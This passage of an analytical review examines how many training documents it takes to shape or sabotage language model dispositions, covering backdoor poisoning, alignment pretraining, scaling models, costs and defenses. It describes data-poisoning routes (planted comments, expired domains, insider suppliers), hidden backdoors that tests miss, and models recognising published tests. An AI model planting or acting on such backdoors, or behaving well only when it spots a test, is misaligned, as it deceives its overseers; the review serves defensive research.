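| Graf and colleagues (†) | Preference for a company | 0.065–1.3 billion | 26,000 to 52 million tokens (0.001–0.1%) | Size and corpus together, share | 3–21 points | Mostly lost, more so in larger models |
| Tice and colleagues | Choices of an AI in dilemmas | 6.9 billion | 5.5 billion tokens (1%) | Content and timing | Misalignment from 45% to 9% | About four fifths of the gap remained |
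| OpenAI | The same, plus chat and agent tests | Similar to o4-mini | 340 million tokens (share unknown) | Content | Measured only after post-training | Small on familiar questions, none on average for agents |
| Baines and colleagues † | Following a charter | 12, 27 and about 110 billion | 1 million to 1 billion tokens (half of the added stage) | Size, dose | Similar at 12 and 27 billion | Mostly lost after reinforcement learning |
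| Bowen and colleagues † | Harmful compliance, political bias | 1.5–72 billion | Up to 100 fine-tuning examples (2%) | Size, dose | Stronger in larger models | No later stage |
| Schreiber and Goldstein † | Broad misalignment from insecure code | 4–671 billion | 5,400 fine-tuning examples (100%) | Size | Stronger in larger models | No later stage |

Only Souly and colleagues and Graf and colleagues varied the size of the pretraining corpus. The main sign that a disposition depends on the share of harmful examples comes from fine-tuning, where Wang and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good examples suppressed broad misalignment. But the company preference had no trigger and still needed a nearly constant amount of poison, so the presence of a trigger can't fully explain whether the count or the share matters.

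### Competition from ordinary text

A trigger is usually a string that ordinary text never contains, so the model learns how to continue after it only from the poisoned documents, and another trillion tokens of web pages won't correct what it learned. Ordinary text can counteract a change to a disposition, however, because the web is full of text about how AI systems and people behave, and a larger corpus contains more of it.

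The backdoor experiments fit this account. When Souly and colleagues tested strings that resembled the trigger, their models mostly behaved normally. The models had evidently tied the behaviour to the exact string, so similar strings in ordinary text would have done little to weaken that association.

In their fine-tuning experiment on Llama, the researchers matched every poisoned example with one harmful request that lacked the trigger and was followed by a refusal. The rest of the dataset was harmless, and when they increased that part a hundredfold, they added no refusals. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute a backdoor, but it doesn't show what a hundredfold increase in refusals would have done.

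Removing a backdoor gives a more direct test. Canale (2026, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*) planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Between 128 and 256 corrective examples removed the backdoor when they contained the trigger. Safety training without the trigger left the backdoor in place at four of the five sizes.

A trigger's rarity may also help a model learn it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) examined a model of 20 million parameters trained on more text than it could store, and found that the documents with the rarest words were typically the best memorized. The model could reproduce one sequence of Japanese words in full from a single token. This is a tiny model and a test of verbatim recall, but a poisoned document with an unusual trigger has the same advantage.

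### A toy model of competing documents

A toy model, which comes from none of these studies, shows how competition could produce both rules. Suppose that n inserted documents teach a behaviour and that the model weighs them against everything else it has learned about the same situation. With a trigger, the only opposition is a general expectation that text continues normally. Let this be worth a fixed number of documents, a:

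probability of the behaviour = n/(n + a)

If a is 250, then 2,500 inserted documents give a probability of 91 percent, whatever the size of the corpus. For a disposition, the opposition consists of m competing documents in the ordinary data:

probability of the behaviour = n/(n + m)

With n = 2,500 and m = 10,000, the probability is 20 percent. In a larger corpus, where m is 20 times as large (200,000) and n is still 2,500, the probability falls to 1.2 percent. Raising it back to 20 percent requires increasing n to 50,000 documents, which is the same share as before.

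Most real behaviours would face both kinds of opposition. Solving for the number of documents that gives a probability p then yields

n = (a + m) × p/(1 − p)

Since m grows in proportion to the corpus, the exponent β at any corpus size is m/(a + m). It is near zero while m is small relative to a, and approaches one as the corpus grows. A behaviour can therefore appear to need a constant count in small experiments and a constant share at larger scale. Canale proves a general version of this for alignment, showing that if the effort it takes is a sum of power laws with different exponents, curves fitted to small models underestimate the exponent for large ones.

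Shifting the company preference by 11 points took about 380,000 tokens in a corpus of 2.6 billion and 490,000 in a corpus of 52 billion. A power law through those two points gives about 850,000 tokens for a corpus of 33 trillion, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. A fixed amount plus a constant share also fits both points exactly, but gives 74 million. Neither number is a forecast, because the doses are rough and the models also differed in size, but the two curves are hard to tell apart with small experiments.

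The toy model may also explain why the preference behaved so much like a backdoor. Few web pages compare Citroën with Renault, so m may have been small even without a trigger. The clean base models that Graf and colleagues trained fit this explanation, scoring between 52 and 55 percent, close to the 50 percent of a model with no preference. But plentiful, balanced evidence could equally produce such scores. If scarcity is the reason, whether a preference behaves like a backdoor depends on how much ordinary text bears on the same situations, and an exact trigger is the extreme case, where there is almost none.

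Halder and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their regression model, in which each training example involves one randomly chosen feature. With D examples and P features, the number of clean examples per feature follows a Poisson distribution with mean (1 − ε)D/P, where ε is the poisoned share. If ε is small and there is one example for every ten features, a feature that has received a poisoned example has about a 90 percent chance of having no clean example to oppose it. With ten examples per feature, that chance is less than one in 20,000.

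### Where the toy model fails

Counting documents gives the wrong answer for the experiment that matters most here. The filter that Tice and colleagues used flagged about 50 billion tokens of text related to AI. If all of it competed with their 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic, aligned documents, the toy model would predict that the documents remove about 10 percent of the misalignment. In the base model they removed 80 percent. To match that, each synthetic token would have to count as much as 36 flagged ones. This is possible, since the filter also flagged much text unrelated to an AI's conduct, and the synthetic documents closely matched the test questions. But the toy model can't predict how much weight a document should get, so that would have to be measured in experiments.

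The toy model also treats each document as evidence about only one situation. Tice and colleagues' documents improved answers to the textbook questions by about as much as they improved answers to the questions the documents were based on. Their rewritten novels had much less effect. How far a document's effect generalizes depends on its content and may also depend on model size.

Timing is a more serious problem for the toy model, in which the order of documents makes no difference. Adding 500 million tokens after midtraining lowered the base model's misalignment rate further than spreading 5.5 billion throughout training. Recent text evidently affects a model more than older text. If the effect of older text fades quickly, only the competing documents in the last part of training matter, and their number need not grow with the corpus. A disposition could then require a constant share of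 the corpus when developers spread the documents through pretraining, but something closer to a constant amount when they add them at the end.

### What larger models learn from each example

Larger models may also make up for dilution by learning more from each document. Research on memorization measures this fairly directly. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters had to be trained on a passage about 64 times before it could reproduce a substantial part of it. A model with 3 billion needed about 32 repetitions, and one with 8 billion needed 16. Extending the trend, the paper suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model might need two or three.

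To see when this offsets dilution, it helps to separate the two influences in the formula for the dose:

dose needed = c × D^b / N^g

Here b describes how the dose grows as the corpus grows at a fixed model size, and g describes how it shrinks as the number of parameters grows at a fixed corpus size. If the corpus and the model grow in proportion, β = b − g.

For the gibberish backdoor, b seems to be near zero, because Souly and colleagues found little difference when they varied the corpus fourfold at a fixed model size. It is above zero for memorized passages. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted the same book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts into corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens. They repeated each text a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus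 and 0.016 percent of the larger. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on each corpus, and those trained on the larger one memorized the texts less well.

This is evidence that dilution doesn't work only through competition, since nothing on the web contradicts an invented person's birthday. Forgetting is another likely cause, because a larger corpus puts more text between one appearance of a passage and the next. Wei and colleagues also trained six models with the texts inserted at different phases of training, and found that models can forget text they stop seeing. They therefore advise developers to place sensitive data early. A developer who wants a disposition to last would instead place the data for it late.

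It is less clear why this kind of dilution did not appear to weaken the backdoor. One possible reason is that all 250 poisoned documents taught the same simple association, while the *Hubble* models had to memorize each passage separately. Souly and colleagues also tested widely spaced doses, which could hide a mild effect. Their longest runs used 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the 1-billion-parameter *Hubble* models trained on about 100 or 500, so dilution may become noticeable only in longer training.

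*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that the proportion of training text a model memorizes rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the model's size. The first generation of Olmo had the lowest memorization rate of the model families tested, which the paper attributes partly to its larger training corpus and partly to a less advanced training method.

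### Thresholds in the mixing ratio

Because a model's capacity is limited, a fact's share of the training data can determine whether the model learns it, even when the model sees it thousands of times. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's employer. In a model of 70 million parameters, recall stayed near zero until biographies made up about 30 percent of the mixture. A 410-million-parameter model, given four times as many biographies, recalled almost none of the details when biographies made up 30 percent of the mixture, but about 80 percent of them when the share was 40 percent.

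Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20 percent, the researchers continued training until the smaller model had seen each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times. Recall remained near zero in both, so a fixed count of exposures isn't enough in these conditions.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a problem of packing a knapsack. A model with capacity M reduces its average error most by storing whatever is worth the most per unit of capacity. Suppose its error on web text is C + A/M^α. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then reduces the error by αA/M^(α+1). A fact is worth storing only if it appears often enough to save more than that, so the threshold frequency is

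f ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

Larger models have already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so rarer facts become worth storing. To test the formula, the researchers grouped 10,000 biographies by how often they appeared in training and found the rarest group that each model size could learn. This frequency threshold fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.15, compared with 1.28 predicted from the error on web text. The threshold fell similarly in existing Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, where the researchers used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact appears in the training data.

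This result connects the two scaling rules. The number of times a fact must appear is its threshold frequency multiplied by the size of the corpus, so b is 1 and g is 1.15. At a fixed model size, the fact needs a constant share of the corpus. When the corpus grows in proportion to the model, β is −0.15, and a tenfold increase in both lowers the required count by about 30 percent. Someone who tested only Chinchilla-optimal models would see a nearly constant count and might miss the share rule. A small model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter would need far more documents.

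The backdoor doesn't follow this pattern, since its b is near zero. A single association takes up very little capacity, whereas the biographies filled much of what these small models could store. A disposition may also take up little capacity if thousands of documents all express one regularity, such as an AI admitting its mistakes. It may take up more, as the biographies did, if the model has to learn separately what to do in each kind of dilemma.

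When biographies made up a small share of the training mixture, Gu and colleagues raised the 410-million-parameter model's recall from near zero to 37 percent by discarding half of the biographies and keeping their share the same. This worked because each remaining biography appeared twice as often. By analogy, a small number of alignment documents might have more effect if they covered fewer principles. But O'Brien and colleagues' experiments are evidence against narrowing the documents too far, because documents about several kinds of misbehaviour protected their models better than documents about one. Gu and colleagues tested only recall and simple calculation, and did not measure anything like a disposition.

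### Separate updates

The hypothesis that learning a behaviour takes a certain number of successive gradient steps explains less of the difference. Souly and colleagues point out that grouping samples in the same batch raises the number of samples needed only when a batch contains many of them, which they don't expect in a realistic attack.

When alignment documents make up one percent of the corpus, the number of training steps is unlikely to be the limiting factor. Tice and colleagues' main run averaged nearly 60 of these documents per batch. With a tenth as many, each batch would still have had about six, so just as many updates would have included them. Their late run also worked with only about 240 updates, so a disposition doesn't need tens of thousands of steps when each step contains a lot of relevant text.

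The arrangement of the steps may matter more for how long the behaviour lasts. Souly and colleagues implanted the switch to German using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches. All three backdoors worked almost perfectly at first but decayed differently over at least 1,700 steps of clean training. One weakened faster than another early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers draw no conclusion about which arrangement makes a backdoor last longest.

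### Elasticity

Another argument for a share rule is that pretraining keeps pulling a model back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. Their argument starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. They treat pretraining and alignment data as two datasets that one model of limited size has to compress together. Further training on a small third dataset then worsens the compression of both, and under their assumptions the change is inversely proportional to each dataset's size:

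size of dataset × change in fit = constant

Two springs joined end to end behave the same way, because the same force stretches the softer one further. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times the size of the alignment data, a disturbance should move the model 1,000 times as far from its alignment training as from its pretraining. The alignment data would have to grow in proportion to the pretraining data to stay equally protected.

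Ji and colleagues tested two consequences. In the first experiment, they saved versions of a model at successive points in fine-tuning and trained each on answers written by the others. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers produced a lower training loss than the reverse in every comparison, across three Llama models and three datasets. The gap was sometimes clear (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes negligible (0.2320 against 0.2327). The loss could also have been lower simply because the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers.

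In the second experiment, models were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models given more positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster, and the decline then levelled off. The early decline was steeper with each increase in model size among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with each increase in pretraining text among TinyLlama versions trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

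These experiments support the claim about scale only weakly, because they cover just three model sizes and a 1.5-fold range of pretraining data. The negative examples also taught the behaviour that the researchers then measured. A larger model might therefore decline faster because it learns more from each negative example, as Bowen and colleagues found for poison, without any pull from pretraining. Ji and colleagues list the assumed distribution of the data as the main limitation of their theory, and they leave it to future work to establish quantitatively whether elasticity increases with the number of parameters. Their theorem also ignores the order of training, so it has the same difficulty with late documents as the toy model.

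Tice and colleagues saw no sign of elasticity when they trained their finished models further on unrelated material. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which adopts Ji and colleagues' framework, suggests a possible reason: reversion comes mainly from examples whose answers differ sharply from the aligned model's predictions. Multiple-choice questions and Python exercises would contain few such examples, whereas the harmful advice that did undo the models' alignment would contain many. If so, the content of later training matters at least as much as the size of the pretraining corpus.

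### Measuring the effort across model sizes

Canale's study comes closest to measuring how alignment data scales, although it concerns fine-tuning and not pretraining. Canale defines the alignment burden as the effort a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target, and models it as

B = a × N^α

Canale reviewed earlier work and found no paper that had measured this directly. The reported trends also disagreed. For instance, larger models tended to be more sycophantic but also better calibrated. Canale then applied one fine-tuning recipe to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with the analysis fixed in advance.

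The compute needed to correct the risky dispositions that models stated in two-choice questions grew as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for false answers and 0.89 for sycophancy, though Canale regards the sycophancy result as too uncertain to classify. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times examples, so subtracting one from each exponent gives the trend in the number of examples. A model ten times larger needs about a third as many examples to correct stated risky dispositions, a tenth as many for false answers, and nearly as many for sycophancy. The advantage of larger models therefore seems to vary a great deal between dispositions.

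It may also weaken as models grow. For stated dispositions and false answers, the local exponents rose at the larger sizes towards one, the value at which the number of examples would stop falling. The result for false answers became much weaker when Canale set the target relative to each model's initial error, which suggests that larger models needed less training partly because they had less to correct. Canale repeated both measurements on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found similar results, but the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model.

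These measurements are evidence only about g in the formula with separate exponents for corpus and model. They are also preliminary, as they come from a single-author preprint that relied on two-choice questions and low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts a model through a small number of added parameters.

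## What the results imply for cost and fragility in frontier models

None of these measurements determines β for a disposition, so any estimate of the data needed to shape a frontier model has to cover a range of values. Tice and colleagues added 5.5 billion synthetic tokens to a corpus of 550 billion. *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a corpus of about 36 trillion tokens, 65 times as large. To get the same effect with a corpus that size, a developer would need 5.5 billion synthetic tokens if β = 0, about 44 billion if β = 0.5, and 360 billion if β = 1.

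More recently disclosed training sets are somewhat smaller. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and Microsoft (2026) reports 30 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1. NVIDIA (2026) used over 20 trillion for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has only 3 billion active parameters. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion, and *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion for a model with a trillion parameters.

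All of these figures come from developers that chose to publish them. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. They found that 37 releases gave adequate information on the size of the corpus, but only two did so for the computation used in the final training run. They covered only models with downloadable parameters. The figure of 36 trillion tokens is an assumption when applied to closed models such as Claude and GPT.

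### The price of a dose

The cost comes from writing the documents and training on them. The cost of writing them depends on the model used. When DeepSeek released its V4 models in 2026, a million tokens of output cost $0.28 from V4-Flash, $3.48 from V4-Pro and $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. Tice and colleagues put the cost of a run with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens at $35,000, which is about $9 per billion tokens for each billion active parameters. At that rate, Qwen3-235B, with 22 billion active parameters, would cost about $200 per billion tokens to train, or $7.3 million for all 36 trillion. This estimate covers only the processor time for one successful run, not staff, failed runs or earlier experiments.

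| | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tokens | 5.5 billion | 44 billion | 360 billion |
| Share of the corpus | 0.015% | 0.12% | 1% |
| Writing with V4-Flash | $1,500 | $12,000 | $100,000 |
| Writing with V4-Pro | $19,000 | $150,000 | $1.3 million |
| Writing with Claude Opus 4.7 | $140,000 | $1.1 million | $9 million |
| Training on the documents | $1,100 | $9,000 | $73,000 |

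If changing a model's dispositions takes the same number of documents at every model size, the cost is trivial compared with a $7.3 million training run, whichever model writes the documents. If it takes a constant share of the training data, writing the documents and training on them adds about 2 percent to the cost of the run with V4-Flash and 18 percent with V4-Pro, while using Claude Opus 4.7 would cost more than the run itself.

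Tice and colleagues used cheap models to write their documents, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and open models of 12 to 32 billion parameters. They paid between $0.36 and $0.73 per million tokens, between the two DeepSeek prices. The resulting documents were good enough to change a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's experience with rewriting suggests that changing what an agent does may take better documents, and the table leaves out the cost of the prompts, discarded drafts and revisions they require. Repeating documents lowers the cost. Baines and colleagues showed their models every document four times, and a developer who did the same would pay for only a quarter of the writing.

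The constant-share rule becomes easier to afford as models grow. If s is the synthetic share of the corpus, w the cost of writing a token and t the cost of training on one, then

added cost / cost of the run = s × (1 + w/t)

A larger model costs more to train per token, but writing the data costs the same, so the added cost is a smaller percentage. If V4-Pro writes 1 percent of the training data, the added cost falls from 18 percent for a model with 22 billion active parameters to about 9 percent for one with 49 billion.

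Closed frontier models probably cost far more than $7.3 million to train. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that such runs then cost about $100 million and that models in development would cost about $1 billion. He expected runs to cost $5 to 10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The most expensive entry in the table is less than 1 percent of $1 billion, though a run of that size might also use a larger corpus.

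Using 360 billion synthetic tokens would not be unusual either. Alibaba generated trillions of tokens of textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code for Qwen3, and VentureBeat reports that Arcee used over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large. A developer already producing synthetic data could add documents about AI conduct.

The smaller dose that Tice and colleagues added after midtraining, 500 million tokens, is cheaper under every rule. For a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, it grows to 4 billion tokens with β = 0.5 and 33 billion with β = 1. Writing it with V4-Pro would cost about $1,700 for 500 million tokens, $14,000 for 4 billion or $114,000 for 33 billion. With Claude Opus 4.7, the range would be $12,500 to $820,000. The higher figures may be overestimates if documents added late in training compete mainly with other recent text.

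Adding the documents late in training saves the most money on experiments. Kutasov and colleagues say that going through many versions of a dataset was one of the most important parts of their work. Testing a new version after midtraining, as Tice and colleagues did, means training on about a billion tokens. At the rate above, that costs some $200 for a model like Qwen3-235B, plus post-training and evaluation. Testing a recipe that spreads the documents through pretraining requires another pretraining run, which costs $7.3 million. So the timing of the documents may affect a developer's budget more than β does.

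### From cheap shaping to cheap sabotage

Even if a few thousand dollars' worth of text can improve a model's dispositions, an outsider who can only post text on the web may not be able to ruin them for the same amount. The outsider would have to get enough text into the corpus, documents about badly behaved AI would have to do harm as reliably as the other documents do good, and the harm would have to last through the developer's later training. The evidence on dispositions gives reason to doubt all three conditions.

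A dose that costs little to write can still be very large. The 500 million tokens that worked late in training consist of nearly 700,000 documents. A developer can place these directly in the training data, but Graf and colleagues estimate that an outsider posting comments would have about a 0.13 percent chance of success per attempt. Getting that many documents into the corpus would take about 500 million attempts if β = 0 and about 33 billion if β = 1. Each document would also have to survive as a comment of more than 500 words, while the insertions that Graf and colleagues tested averaged under 40.

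An outsider with a narrower aim would need much less data. For the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, an 11-point shift in preference between two companies took roughly 490,000 tokens, or about 10,000 short comments and 7 million attempts. A large automated campaign could perhaps manage that. But fine-tuning removed most of the shift, and a preference for Citroën over Renault is much narrower than a general willingness to deceive.

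It also matters whether the text pushes a model toward or away from alignment. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, documents about misaligned AI made the finished models worse only when they came late in training. An outsider's posts would mostly be scattered through pretraining instead.

Developers choose when to use their documents, how to format them, how often to repeat them and what training follows. Outsiders control little of this, though they can influence repetition by posting the same text on many pages. When Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents, just as many of their insertions survived, presumably because the rest of each page was different.

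Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily saturate the available text in a language with little online material. There would be less ordinary text to dilute the inserted documents. They also cite Carlini and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that an attacker could buy expired web domains that public datasets still link to. This gives the attacker a place in a known dataset, rather than a small chance that a random page will be included in one.

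The argument is much stronger for people who are already involved in training. An employee or a supplier of synthetic data might be able to insert documents late in training and in the most effective format, which would give them most of the developer's advantages. Such suppliers can provide a large part of the corpus. Arcee, for example, produced its synthetic data with an outside firm, DatologyAI. For someone in that position, a dose costing a few thousand dollars would be cheap, and a low β would make the dose easy to hide among trillions of other tokens.

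Anyone who can fine-tune a model controls its last stage of training. At that stage, Paulo and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples of bad advice to make a model broadly misaligned. When a developer releases a model's parameters, the model's dispositions therefore remain easy to change, whatever the value of β for pretraining.

### Backdoors that ordinary tests miss

The argument that a little data could sabotage a model, because a little data can shape it, needs fewer assumptions when the sabotage is a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed for a backdoor that triggers gibberish stayed constant, at 250. If that holds in a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, those documents would make up one token in 86 million. The obstacle would be getting them into the corpus, not the cost of producing them, and Anthropic observes that an attacker who was certain of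 getting one page in could make that page longer.

Backdoors are also harder for developers to find than changes in disposition. A disposition strong enough to matter should affect many ordinary situations, including some that developers test, but a backdoor can leave all of those unchanged. An outsider can insert a simple backdoor with far less text than it takes to change a disposition, and with less risk of detection.

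So far, the pretraining backdoors that needed little data have been harmless, and the harmful one that Hu and colleagues tested barely worked at low doses. It would be a mistake to conclude from these experiments that a low dose is enough to cause serious harm.

A behaviour tied to a broad trigger, such as the coding format in Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, could be more troublesome than a general disposition or a behaviour tied to an exact string. The trigger may be specific enough that little ordinary text counteracts the behaviour and testers overlook it, yet common enough that users activate it by accident. The number of pretraining documents needed to create such a behaviour is unknown.

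### The effect of public discussion

Text can affect a model even when nobody intends harm. Filtering out ordinary text about AI lowered the misalignment rate in Tice and colleagues' base models by 14 points, and by 4 to 6 points after post-training. Public discussion of AI therefore seems to have some influence on the finished model, but much less than the documents added on purpose.

There is little reason to expect this influence to grow with scale alone. Developers take the discussion from the same web as the rest of the training data, so its amount grows roughly in proportion to the corpus. Its effect would therefore stay about the same under a constant-share rule. Under a constant-count rule, a corpus of 550 billion tokens may already contain more than enough of it, and a larger corpus would add little.

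Single articles or films should matter even less. In a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, the same filter would flag over 3 trillion tokens. Only part of that text concerns how an AI behaves, but changing the corpus's general picture of AI would still take an enormous amount of new writing.

Writing about a particular model or test is different, because there may be little other text on the subject. Kutasov and colleagues used models that finished pretraining before Anthropic published its blackmail scenarios, so the pretraining data could not have included descriptions of them. Later models may have been trained on such descriptions. A model trained on text about a test may recognise the test and behave well for that reason, or may have learned from the published results how an AI is expected to behave in it. Safety researchers could therefore make their own tests less reliable by publishing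 their work, without changing how models behave elsewhere.

### Whether later training erases the effect

Whether the effect lasts depends on what the later training rewards. In Tice and colleagues' study, ordinary fine-tuning left most of the effect in place. Islam and Zaman cite a 2026 study by Minder and colleagues in which changes to pretraining still had effects after identical post-training, although that method also needed a later step to tie the behaviour to the assistant's persona. By contrast, there was no average difference on agent tasks after OpenAI's reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering.

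Anthropic's evidence doesn't yet settle the question for frontier training, because the reinforcement learning in its test rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that encourages it. Anthropic says its August 2026 study of automated alignment research did not test whether improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

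Later safety training can also reinforce a disposition with little extra effort. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, most of the existing training environments consisted of a harmful request and at most a short system prompt. The researchers kept the requests but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and wrote more varied system prompts. Misconduct in the agent tests then fell noticeably faster during reinforcement learning, although none of the new environments asked the model to act as an agent. The researchers warn that developers are rapidly expanding reinforcement learning for capabilities, and that older safety data may not generalise to these new settings.

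If later training weakens a disposition, a developer can add more documents or examples. Even under the constant-share rule, a second late dose written by V4-Pro would cost little more than $100,000 for a model like Qwen3-235B. The greater danger is that the developer won't notice the loss, because the tests resemble the documents more than they resemble real use. Later training is more likely to erase the effects of outsiders' text than those of the developer's, since most outside text comes earlier and nobody renews it, though backdoors are again an exception.

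### What developers do and recommend

Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has applied their methods for training on alignment data to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has observed improvements. But they ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and say they have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale. Tice and colleagues recommend that other developers plan pretraining for alignment as well as for capabilities.

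Since the Claude 4 family, Anthropic has assessed alignment during training to find unwanted dispositions. It now looks for the cause of a failure, tries remedies in small experiments, and monitors the full training run for the expected improvement. It also keeps some tests unlike the training data, so that a good result gives some evidence of how the model will behave in new situations. These assessments would find a backdoor only if a test happened to contain its trigger, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they haven't tested.

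Developers describe the training data itself in more general terms. Microsoft lists "clean, trustworthy data" among its principles and says MAI-Thinking-1 learned from publicly available and licensed human-written text. Alibaba labelled over 30 trillion tokens for qualities including educational value and safety, then used the labels to select individual documents. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the developers removed mass-produced and templated web pages to avoid model collapse, the loss of quality that can result from training on other models' output. Such filters might also catch crude poisoning, but fluent opinions planted in a comment section would look much like the text around them.

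Graf and colleagues propose defenses against text inserted into web pages. Developers could remove comments before training or filter them more strictly than the rest of the page. They could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find text that others have added. Website operators could require accounts, limit how fast users post, and look for repetitive comments. The publishing system WordPress is used on 85 percent of the pages with comments, so changes to it would have a wide effect.

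The value of a filter depends on β. A filter that stops 99 percent of inserted text forces an attacker to insert a hundred times as much. That may put a disposition out of reach if it needs hundreds of thousands of documents, while for a backdoor that needs 250, it raises the number of attempts from 190,000 to 19 million. An attacker who controls part of a trusted source may avoid the filter, however. Recording where documents came from and who supplied or changed them would help against that kind of access, as would checking synthetic data before using it late in training.

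Developers publish too little documentation for outsiders to check much of this. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the later one disclosed less in 11 cases and more in six. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 out of 24 over its last few releases. Islam and Zaman recommend that developers state which information about earlier models still applies.

Fuller disclosure also helps attackers choose which sources and filters to target, as Graf and colleagues note of open datasets. A breakdown of the corpus by subject would help attackers less than a list of websites would, and it would help researchers estimate how much ordinary text about AI an added dose has to compete with. Only three of the 41 releases met the criterion for such a breakdown.
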